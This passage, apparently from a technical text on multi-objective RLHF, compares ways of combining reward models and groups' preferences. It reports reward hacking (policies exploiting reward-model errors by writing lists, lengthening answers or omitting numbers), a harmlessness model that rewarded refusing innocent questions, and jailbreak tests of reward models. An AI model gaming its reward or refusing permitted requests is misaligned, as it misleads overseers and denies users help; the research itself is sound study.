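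Later methods have outperformed rewarded soups. Shi and colleagues' decoding method, described earlier, generally beat merging. Lee and colleagues trained a single Llama-2-7B model that takes the desired weights in its prompt, with an adversary choosing the weights during training. They measured the area that each front covers, so larger is better. Their model scored 10.6 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 8.8 for rewarded soups, and 8.9 for humor and helpfulness, compared with 5.5. On one dataset it needed about 9 GPU hours, compared with 19 for rewarded soups and 102 for eleven separate runs on weighted sums.

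People who train on a series of weighted sums usually space the weights evenly, for instance at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Jiang and colleagues explain why this gives unevenly spaced results. Changing the weight w moves a point along the front, and they define the traversal speed v(w) as the distance the point moves per unit of weight. Two neighboring weights give very different policies where the speed is high, while a wide range of weights gives nearly the same policy where it is low.

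The town is an extreme case. At β = 0.1, the odds of A against B are e^(80(w − 0.5)), where w is group 1's weight. Of eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, five give A at least 99.97% of the time, five give B at least that often, and one gives an even split. The policy gives A between 10% and 90% of the time only when w is between 0.473 and 0.527. If both groups scored C at 2.5, there would also be a range where changing the weight has little effect, because under very strong optimization every weight between 0.375 and 0.625 gives C.

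To space the results evenly, Jiang and colleagues add up the speed from 0 to w and divide by the total length of the front. This gives the fraction of the front covered by the time the dial reaches w,

Φ(w) = ∫₀ʷ v(p) dp / ∫₀¹ v(p) dp.

Choosing the weights at which Φ equals 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on gives evenly spaced points along the front. For a language model Φ is unknown, so their algorithm trains with an initial set of weights, estimates Φ from the distances between neighboring results, picks better weights and repeats. In tests on simulated control tasks and language-model alignment, it covered the front more evenly than other methods given the same amount of training.

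Whether policies are evenly spaced still depends on the units of the rewards. The distance between two policies is measured between their scores, so on a curved front, doubling one reward's scale changes which policies count as evenly spaced.

The front also depends on what the reward models measure. Before any reward training, Lee and colleagues compared how their harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked pairs of answers, and found that the two agreed only 26% of the time. For summary quality and faithfulness, agreement was 44%, close to chance, and there was much less of a trade-off. But part of the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness was spurious. On one dataset, the harmlessness model gave high scores for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness model, not used in training, penalized the same refusals. When harmlessness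 was scored with this second model, the policies with the most weight on harmlessness were worse on both criteria.

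## Averages, minimums and penalties when reward models are mistaken

The harmlessness model that rewarded refusals to explain the benefits of yogurt was mistaken, and changing its weight would only have changed how much the mistake counted. Every learned reward model makes errors like this, and optimization tends to favor answers that benefit from them. If a developer samples thousands of answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer is more likely than most to be one the reward model overrates. When several reward models should be measuring the same thing and one scores an answer far higher than the others do, that score is suspect, and the developer can combine the scores in a way that allows for a possible error.

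### Four ways to combine five copies

Suppose a company trains five copies of one reward model that differ only by chance. The table shows their scores for four answers to a prompt, along with the true quality of each answer, which the company can't see.

| Answer | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance | Second-lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored correctly | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
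| Overrated by one copy | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.52 | 1 |
| Underrated by one copy | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.68 | 3 |
| Overrated by every copy | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging reduces an error but does not remove it. One copy scores the second answer 8 points too high, which raises the answer's mean score by 1.6 and puts it ahead of two better answers. Reward scores have no upper limit, so a policy can still gain reward from one copy's error if the error is large enough.

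The pointwise minimum prevents this, because an answer can't score well unless every copy scores it well. But a single mistaken low score can then put a good answer at the bottom of the ranking. This happens to the best answer in the table, because one copy mistakenly gives it a 0.

The variance penalty is a compromise that scores an answer by the mean of the reward models' scores minus λ times their variance, where λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Once one model's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, raising that score further lowers the policy's combined reward. The penalty is the same whether the outlying model scores an answer too high or too low, so it also lowers the combined score of an answer that one model underrates.

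A lower quantile is a score that only a given share of the copies fall below. With five copies, a simple version is to use the second-lowest score. This tolerates one copy that scores an answer too high or too low, and here it is the only rule that ranks the first three answers correctly. It would fail if two copies shared an error that made their scores too low.

All four rules rank the worst answer first because the copies give it similarly high scores. Adding a constant to one copy's scores can change both the minimum and the variance. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, calls centering each copy's scores around zero a crucial step that developers often overlook.

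Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. Imagine an opponent who can shift weight from the copies with high scores to the copies with low ones, but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest total the opponent can reach, including the payment, is

−τ log( (1/K) Σ e^(−r_k/τ) ),

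where K is the number of copies. When τ is very large, shifting weight costs too much and the result is the mean. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. In between, the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ) is an approximation, exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

The approximation can be poor when one copy's score is far from the others. For the second answer in the table, the formula with τ = 1 gives 1.22, while the corresponding variance penalty gives −2.52, which is lower than any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer details of a distribution. They are barely enough to estimate the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

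### Five copies and a gold scorer

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in a setting where they could measure overoptimization directly. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which answer was labeled better. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

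They first tried best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the combined reward picks one. This doesn't change the language model, but it shifts the distribution of final answers from the original by a KL divergence of about log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 8.4 at the largest n they tried, 12,500.

With accurate labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules did up to 30% better on the gold score than a single reward model, and none overoptimized. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the advantage grew to about 75%, but the mean overoptimized, so searching through more answers eventually made the chosen answer worse. The minimum and the variance penalty did not overoptimize.

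In PPO training without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large (β = 0.2), and the policy improved much less.

The copies' disagreement during training helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but only to about 1.2 times when it trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving toward answers that some copies overrated.

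The results didn't depend much on λ, and four copies did about as well as five and clearly better than three. The λ of 0.1 is far below the theoretical recommendation. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to β, which would make λ equal to 50 at β = 0.01. They say a freely chosen λ may be making up for badly calibrated variance estimates. That could be right, but their rule isn't much use as a default if it gives a value 500 times too large.

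A more basic limitation of the experiment is that the gold model both labeled the training data and scored the results. If it overrates long answers, the small reward models learn to overrate them too, and the policy's longer answers count as an improvement. The experiment can't detect mistakes the small models learned from the gold model, only places where they differ from it.

### Errors that every copy shares

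Eisenstein and colleagues instead used human comparisons and reward models that differed more from one another. They made 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained copies of the language model T5 five times, then grouped them into two kinds of ensemble. One kind had five models with different pretraining seeds, and the other had five that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, much like the reward models Coste and colleagues used.

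Ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained with different seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. In one test, reward models with 3 billion parameters chose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared it with one from the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with the mean of five pretraining seeds.

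The gap was wider when they trained a policy with a weak KL penalty. The next table shows average scores from the larger reward model on an assistant task, for policies trained with rewards from the smallest models (220 million parameters).

| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 0.24 |
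| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.22 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 0.64 |

Quality fell in every row as optimization became stronger, so no ensemble eliminated the problem. Varying the pretraining seeds helped far more than penalizing disagreement. At β = 0.025, the penalty helped the ensemble of similar copies a little but hurt the ensemble of varied models considerably.

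Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how training had changed the policies' outputs. On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human-labeled data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid numerical errors. These changes appeared both in policies trained on single reward models and in policies trained on the mean of five models with different pretraining seeds.

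The researchers suggest that copies of a reward model disagree usefully about answers near the boundary between good and bad, where they have seen many examples. But optimization moves the policy away from the training data, to regions where all the copies may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors matter. If K reward models have errors of variance s² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

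s² (1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K).

With five models and independent errors, this is 20% of the variance for one model. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 60%, and even a thousand models would leave 50%. Meanwhile the expected disagreement among the models, measured as the variance of their scores, is

s² (1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K.

As ρ rises, the ensemble becomes less accurate and its members agree more. A variance penalty therefore weakens as the ensemble's errors grow. In one test, an ensemble of four real reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

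Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the scores can reveal an error that all the models share. If an answer's true quality were 2 points higher than the company thinks and every model's error were 2 points lower, the scores would be the same, and so would any statistic computed from them. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or a careful human review. If that evidence is itself noisy, its noise can't be distinguished from a shared error, so they recommend using two checks whose errors are unrelated.

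### Is the minimum too cautious?

Coste and colleagues got good results with the minimum, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse overall than the alternatives. In their ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds, the minimum had a slightly higher win rate than the mean on summarization when the reward models were smallest (72.7% vs. 72.1%) and a lower one when they were largest (88.3% vs. 90.0%). On the assistant task, its win rate was lower than the mean's at every size.

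Differences in how hard each team searched may help explain the two sets of results. The figures from Eisenstein and colleagues come from choosing the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers, which corresponds to KL divergences of about 3.2 and 2.5. Coste and colleagues searched up to a KL divergence of 8.4, and even there averaging led to overoptimization only when the labels were noisy. A longer search is more likely to find an answer that one copy badly overrates, and noisy labels create more such answers. In a short search with better reward models, taking the minimum probably does more harm by rejecting good answers than it prevents by guarding against overrated ones.

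Hahami and colleagues offer another explanation, that the minimum falls behind when an ensemble is too small or its members are too correlated. The published numbers don't fit the correlation part very well. With the largest summarization models, the minimum trailed the mean by 0.06 points of reward when members shared their pretraining and by 0.10 when they didn't. The minimum depends entirely on the lowest score, so it may suffer more when the members are varied and the lowest score is further from the rest.

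Recent tests haven't strengthened the case for the minimum. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran a close variant of Coste and colleagues' pipeline with human preference labels, 1.1-billion-parameter language models and ensembles of four reward models. Their method trains several specialized copies of parts of a reward model and merges them into one. They used GPT-4.1 nano to compare the policy trained on the merged reward model with policies trained on each kind of ensemble.

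| Ensemble rule used by the opponent | Their method won | Tied | Their method lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

The mean was the strongest opponent and the minimum the weakest, and a second version of their method produced the same order. This evidence is indirect, because the three ensemble policies never competed with one another. The result also complicates the explanation above. The reward models were weak, and similar ensembles trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons picked the preferred answer only about 55% of the time. If caution always helped with poor reward models, the minimum should have done better here.

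Afrin and Shihab compared these rules directly on 120 math problems, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each, and the best single model for 9. A difference of one problem means nothing, and the small language model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between the rules. Using five models did lead to better answers on average than using one.

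Theorists still use the minimum because it makes guarantees easier to prove. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centers each of several reward estimates, then builds its target policy from the lowest. But for a developer with varied and fairly accurate reward models, the evidence favors taking the mean, keeping a KL penalty and putting any extra effort into making the models' errors less alike.

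How well a variance penalty works also depends on how the developer estimates the variance. *RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two methods that need only one trained model, and none was consistently best across datasets and model sizes. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that left the underlying language model unchanged did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They didn't train any policies, so the results don't show how the uncertainty estimates would affect a chatbot.

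### Learning a spread of scores

When copies of a reward model are all trained on everyone's votes, they can give the same middling score to an answer that divides people. To capture that division, Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which trains one reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer.

They built two versions. One is the mean-and-spread model described in the first section. The other divides the range of possible scores into evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each, so it can represent an answer that some people score high and others low, with nobody in between. Both versions model each comparison as drawing a score independently from each answer's distribution and choosing the answer with the higher score. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible.

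The spread these models learn means something different from the spread across an ensemble. With unlimited data, copies of an ordinary reward model should come to agree, but a distributional model should keep predicting a wide spread for a contested answer because people would still disagree about it.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. To measure the effect of not knowing which criterion a rater had used, they divided the variance of the predicted means across answers by that variance plus the average predicted spread. A value of 1 would mean that the answer alone determines its score. The first version got 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two together, so its predictions reflected the mix of two standards in the combined data.

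The main experiment tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Many jailbreaks work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. For each jailbreak prompt, the researchers took one safe response and one harmful response and checked which one each reward model scored higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with people about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. To rank answers cautiously, they scored each one by the 0.01 quantile of its predicted scores, the value that only 1% of those scores fall below.

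| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
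| Full distribution, ranked by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The distributional reward model gave the harmful article a higher mean score than the refusal, but the article's score distribution was also wider, so the refusal had the higher score at the 0.01 quantile.

Compared with an ordinary reward model, the better of the two versions roughly halved the rate of harmful choices but reduced helpfulness by two percentage points. The distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked responses by mean score, so the whole improvement came from using the 0.01 quantile instead. The experiment tested only how reward models rank fixed pairs of responses. A policy trained on the 0.01 quantile could find other weaknesses, as policies do with ordinary scores.

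The learned spread can also be wrong even when the model fits the data perfectly. In the divided town, A and B tie and each beats C with 61% of the vote. A mean-and-spread model can reproduce these votes by giving every answer a standard deviation of 1 and placing A and B 0.40 above C. It fits equally well if A and B have a standard deviation of 3, C has a standard deviation of 0, and A and B are 0.84 above C. Ranking by the 0.01 quantile puts A and B first in the first case and C first in the second. With comparisons among many answers, the votes constrain the spreads more tightly, but Fang and colleagues' result still applies, and the overall scale stays unknown.

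### When nobody is mistaken

Suppose the company mistakes the reward models of the town's two groups for two imperfect copies of the same model. A's scores are 4 and 0, so its mean is 2 and its variance is 4. With λ = ½, the variance penalty gives A and B a combined reward of 0 each and gives C 1. The pointwise minimum gives the same rewards.

At β = 1, the policy answers C 58% of the time and A and B 21% each. Each group's expected reward is then 1.42, compared with 1.84 under averaging and 1.67 before training. At β = 0.1, the policy almost always answers C, and each group's expected reward is about 1. In both cases, training with this safety measure produces a model that everyone in town likes less than the original. Any λ above ¼ ranks C first.

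The same policy could be sensible if the scores were two guesses at one true quality. A score of 4 from one copy and 0 from the other would suggest that the first copy had made the kind of error that optimization exploits. When the scores describe two groups, the 4 and the 0 are both correct, and the penalty lowers the answer's score because people disagree about it. A company that applied such a penalty to every prompt would probably get a model that is evasive about politics, religion and anything else that divides its users.

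Developers sometimes want to suppress contested answers. The article about the stop sign was contested because it was both helpful and harmful, and the cautious ranking in effect let the harmlessness raters veto it. Putting harmlessness first is defensible, but it is a value judgment that the variance of the scores does not justify. The same calculation would let people who dislike an opinion veto an answer that states it.

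A company can't tell rater error from real disagreement if it records only anonymous single votes. The distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues predicts a wider spread both when raters are careless and when their values differ. If an ensemble is trained on pooled votes, a penalty on disagreement among its copies may also fall partly on contested answers. With enough data, the copies should agree that A and B tie in the divided town, but with limited data they also pick up noise in the labels. Coste and colleagues found that their five copies disagreed much more from the start when a quarter of the labels were reversed, and a contested question produces labels that look much the same as reversed ones.

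If the company knows the groups, it can train several copies of the reward model for each group and separate the two kinds of variance. Say group 1's two copies score A at 5 and 3, while group 2's score it at 1 and −1. The variance of all four scores is 5, of which 1 comes from differences between copies within a group and 4 from the difference between the groups. Applying the penalty λ = ½ to the whole variance gives A a combined reward of −0.5, which is below C's 1 if every copy gives C the same score. Applying it only to the variance within groups gives A 1.5, which is above C's. This keeps some protection against faulty copies without penalizing responses because the groups disagree about them. In practice, the company would need more than two copies per group, because a variance estimated from two scores is very unreliable.

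If the company doesn't know the groups, it can ask the same person twice, as described earlier. People who answer carelessly will often contradict themselves, but people with a firm view will repeat it whether or not it's correct. For example, raters who prefer longer summaries, or who wrongly believe that closing a street always ruins its shops, will give the same answer every time. To separate their mistakes from their values, the company needs evidence about the summaries and shops themselves, which more votes can't provide.

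## Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group

When the company scored each answer by the lower of the two groups' scores, both groups liked the resulting model less than the original. The company can still put the worst-off group first by averaging each group's reward over all the policy's replies and then taking the lower average. This rule, called group max-min, chooses the policy whose worst-off group has the highest expected reward.

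### Minimum first or average first

The pointwise-minimum objective is the expected minimum reward, E_π[min_k r_k(y)], while the group max-min objective is the minimum expected reward, min_k E_π[r_k(y)]. Both are maximized after subtracting the usual KL penalty.

The expected minimum and the minimum of the expectations can differ, as they do when a policy chooses between A and B by a fair coin toss. Every reply is worth 0 to one of the groups, so the expected minimum is 0. But each group gets its favorite half the time and averages 2, so the minimum of the expectations is 2.

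| | A, B, C | Expected reward of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.67 |
| Pointwise minimum, β = 1 | 21%, 21%, 58% | 1.42 |
| Group max-min, β = 1 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 1.84 |
| Pointwise minimum, β = 0.1 | almost always C | 1.00 |
| Group max-min, β = 0.1 | 50%, 50%, almost never C | 2.00 |

For any policy, the expected minimum is at most the minimum of the expectations, because an answer's lowest score is never above any group's score for it. The two are equal only if one group gives the lowest score to every answer the policy uses. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) treats the two as separate policies in a small test with five actions and five random reward functions. But papers on language models use "min" for both, and sometimes only the formula shows which one was used in training.

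A chatbot answers many prompts, so the developer also has to decide whether to average over prompts before taking the minimum. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known version of the rule for language models, averages first. Suppose group 1 cares a lot about the street, scoring A at 4 and B at 0, while group 2 cares only a little, scoring A at 0 and B at 1. On another question, about the library, group 2 cares a lot and group 1 only a little. If the developer takes the minimum separately for each question and uses no KL penalty, the policy evens out the rewards on the street question by arguing for closing the street 20% of the time, and each group averages 0.8. If the developer averages over both questions first, the policy can side with group 1 on the street and group 2 on the library, and each group averages 2.

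### Weights set by the problem

Group max-min looks like a departure from the weighted sum, but under a KL penalty it leads back to one. The rule solves

max_π min_k ( E_π[r_k] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ).

The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, since the average is smallest when all the weight is on the lowest number. So we can replace the minimum over groups by a minimum over weights:

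max_π min_w ( Σ w_k E_π[r_k] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ).

This describes a game in which one player picks the policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst. The expression in brackets is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the minimax theorem applies and the players can move in either order without changing the result. Let the opponent move first. Once the weights are fixed, the policy player faces the ordinary problem of maximizing an averaged reward, R_w, and the best achievable value is β log Z(w), where

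Z(w) = Σ π_ref(y) e^(R_w(y)/β).

The opponent therefore picks the weights that minimize β log Z(w), and the group max-min policy is the ordinary optimum for those weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a method that applies the rule while a model writes its answer. The paper also shows that all groups with positive weight have the same expected reward at the minimum, because the slope of β log Z(w) with respect to w_k is group k's expected reward. A group with zero weight has at least as much.

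In the town with a neutral reference model and β = 1, β log Z is 1.76 at equal weights and 1.83 at weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It is lowest at equal weights, so group max-min gives the same policy as an equal average. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have given the groups expected rewards of 2.50 and 1.21.

The rule's weights aren't always equal. Suppose the reference model makes B ten times as likely as A or C. An equal average preserves the ten-to-one ratio between A and B, and at β = 1 the groups get rewards of 0.38 and 3.55. Group max-min gives group 1 a weight of 0.79. This makes A and B equally likely, and each group gets a reward of 1.95.

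These weights also depend on β. At β = 0.1, group 1 needs a weight of only 0.53 to cancel the reference model's bias, but when β is above about 1.74, group 1 gets all the weight and is still worse off. Son and colleagues report the opposite pattern in their experiments, with nearly equal weights under weak optimization (large β) and concentrated weights under strong optimization (small β). Their algorithm starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps. The steps are smaller when optimization is weak, so the algorithm may have stopped before the weights moved far from equal.

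Group max-min therefore changes how the weights are chosen, but not the form of the reward. The policy still depends on a single averaged reward, so it would again be the same in the divided town and the agreeable one. The change is still useful in practice because, under strong optimization, only the narrow range of weights described earlier gives the town both A and B. A developer who picked weights by hand could easily miss that range, but group max-min finds it by checking how each group is doing.

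The argument depends on the KL penalty. Without it, every mixture of A and B scores the same under equal weights, so maximizing the blend doesn't pick out the even split that group max-min requires. The argument also requires rewards to be expected scores. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) points out that the theorem fails when a policy has to win comparisons against an opponent's answers and is judged on the worst of several objectives, so it matters who moves first in that game.

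### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues start with what they call an impossibility result for training on one pooled reward. They define a group's alignment gap as the amount by which the pooled policy falls short of the group's own best policy, measured by the group's reward minus the KL penalty. They then state a lower bound on this gap, proportional to

ε (1 − η) / β²,

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. The gap is thus larger for groups that are small or unusual.

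The direction is plausible, but the formula overstates the gap for small disagreements. By the earlier derivation of the optimal policy, the gap is exactly β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the group's own optimum. When two distributions are close, their KL divergence shrinks with the square of the difference, so a bound proportional to ε can't hold for small ε.

Pooling also causes less of the gap than the word "impossibility" suggests. In the divided town at β = 1, each group's gap is 1.23 under the pooled reward and 1.20 under group max-min. Nearly all of the gap comes from using one policy for two groups that want opposite things, which no choice of reward can fix.

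The method first learns a separate reward model for each group, using a form of expectation-maximization. It doesn't need group labels, but the developer has to know which comparisons came from the same person. The developer picks the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. The algorithm assigns each person to the model that makes their recorded choices most likely, then refits each model to the choices of the people assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, the method sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

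At each step of policy training, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward, finds the group with the lowest, and makes an ordinary PPO update using only that group's reward model. If training goes well, each group's share of the updates acts as its weight.

The first experiment used GPT-2 on film reviews. Of the simulated people, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews without regard to length, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that training on the pooled reward can leave a minority's preference unmet even when meeting it would hardly affect the majority. The experiment is a weaker test of conflict than the town example, because a review can easily be both positive and short, whereas no answer in the town pleases both groups.

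A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 imitating annotators from three pairs of groups. GPT-4 also judged the results, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original. The ratios are of majority to minority users whose preferences went into the pooled reward.

| Training | Pair 1, majority | Pair 1, minority | Pair 2, majority | Pair 2, minority | Pair 3, majority | Pair 3, minority |
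|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

With ten majority users for every minority user, the pooled reward produced models that the minority liked less than the original model. The problem was already present in the reward model. On the first pair, its accuracy on minority preferences fell from 70% at a 1:1 ratio to 42% at 10:1, which is worse than guessing.

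But MaxMin-RLHF learned its own reward models from evenly split users, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. In that row, it leads by 8 points for one group and by 0.8 to 3 points for the other five. The test used 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for about 2 points.

### The missing comparison with an average

The baseline in these experiments uses a pooled reward, while MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward separately and trains for whichever group is worst off. The max-min step would add nothing in a case as symmetrical as the town. We can't tell how much it adds in these experiments, because Chakraborty and colleagues didn't train a policy on the average of their separate reward models.

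*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) suggests that learning separate rewards can account for much of the benefit. Under standard RLHF, agreement with a group's own judgments ranged from 40.3% for the worst-served group to 56.2% for the best-served. Learning rewards separately for clusters of people narrowed this gap from 15.9 points to 9.6. The majority gained 7.3 points and one minority gained 32.8. If these were the best-served and worst-served groups, agreement rose to 63.5% for the majority and 73.1% for the minority, so the majority is now served worst.

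Son and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, though their rewards represent objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not groups of people. Their method samples 16 possible continuations of a partly written answer and predicts how the finished answer would score on each objective. It then computes the max-min weights and keeps the continuation with the best weighted score. With GPT-4o as judge, its worst-case win rate against the original model was 59.1%, slightly higher than the 57.6% for the same procedure with equal weights. The measure also doesn't clearly favor either rule, because it compares each answer's lowest score, which is what the pointwise minimum would maximize.

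The advantage seems clearer when equal weights would sacrifice one objective. On a dataset with five objectives, equal weights raised the other scores at the expense of safety, while the max-min weights improved safety most and gave up little on the other objectives. The method also beat equal weights as the number of objectives grew to ten, although both did worse with more objectives.

A reward model learned only from a small group's own comparisons may be poor. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. With MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups came close to parity only once the minority reached about 20%. The original test used a 20% minority, so it probably gave a favorable picture of how the method treats minorities.

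Their remedy is to learn a common set of features from all groups' comparisons and use each group's own data only to decide how much each feature counts. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF in tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue. It should help most when the groups have much in common.

### Power means and Nash welfare

A developer who finds the average too harsh on minorities and the minimum too extreme can choose something in between. One family of rules is the power means,

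M_p(u) = (Σ a_k u_k^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

where u_k is group k's expected reward and the a_k are fixed weights that sum to one. At p = 1 this is the weighted average, and as p falls toward −∞ it approaches the minimum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of the groups' rewards. Economists call this Nash welfare.

Each of these rules also leads to a weighted average with weights determined by the problem. At the optimum, group k's weight is proportional to a_k u_k^(p−1). Under Nash welfare with equal a_k, a group with half as much reward as another gets twice the weight. The next table applies three of the rules to the town with the biased reference model, using β = 1 and equal a_k.

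| Rule | A, B, C | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 9%, 88%, 3% | 0.38 | 3.55 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 30%, 65%, 5% | 1.25 | 2.65 |
| Group max-min (p = −∞) | 47%, 47%, 5% | 1.95 | 1.95 |

Without a KL penalty, multiplying one group's rewards by a constant doesn't change which policy maximizes Nash welfare, because it multiplies every policy's product by the same amount. The other two lack this property. However, Nash welfare requires positive rewards with a meaningful zero. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) sets the zero by assuming that every reward has the same known average under some baseline policy.

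The order of operations matters for the product, as it does for the minimum. If the company multiplies the groups' scores for each answer, it gets 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, and ends up with the evasive policy again.

Xiong and Singh avoid this by working with expected rewards. They define the set of reward combinations whose power mean reaches a target. In each round, they find the direction from the current rewards to the nearest point in that set, use that direction as the weights of an ordinary weighted sum, and optimize the sum with Shi and colleagues' decoding method. This requires no further training after they train one model per reward.

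At p = 0.5, with equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, their method came within 0.015 of the target. Decoding with fixed weights came within 0.103, and training on a power mean of each answer's scores came within 1.314. They attribute the last result to having to replace negative scores with zero, which removes any training signal below zero.

Their comparison with MaxMin-RLHF at p = −∞ is mixed, although they describe their own results as better. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards was 0.03 with their method and −0.14 with MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humor, it was 1.10 with their method and 1.15 with MaxMin-RLHF. Each reward came from a different model with its own scale, so it is doubtful that the lower number identifies the worse-served objective.

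Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, derive another family from six axioms of social choice theory:

(1/α) log( (1/K) Σ e^(α r_k) ).

Setting α = −1/τ gives the formula that Hahami and colleagues use for uncertain reward models. Their formula ranges from the average to the minimum, and positive values of α extend that range toward the maximum. Adding the same constant to every group's scores changes nothing important, but adding it to only one group's does.

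### A comparison across countries

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several rules for combining rewards in a federated setting, where each group keeps its data and sends only rewards to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model predicted how people would divide among the answers to a survey question, or ranked the answers by popularity. Each country's reward measured how well the output matched its own respondents.

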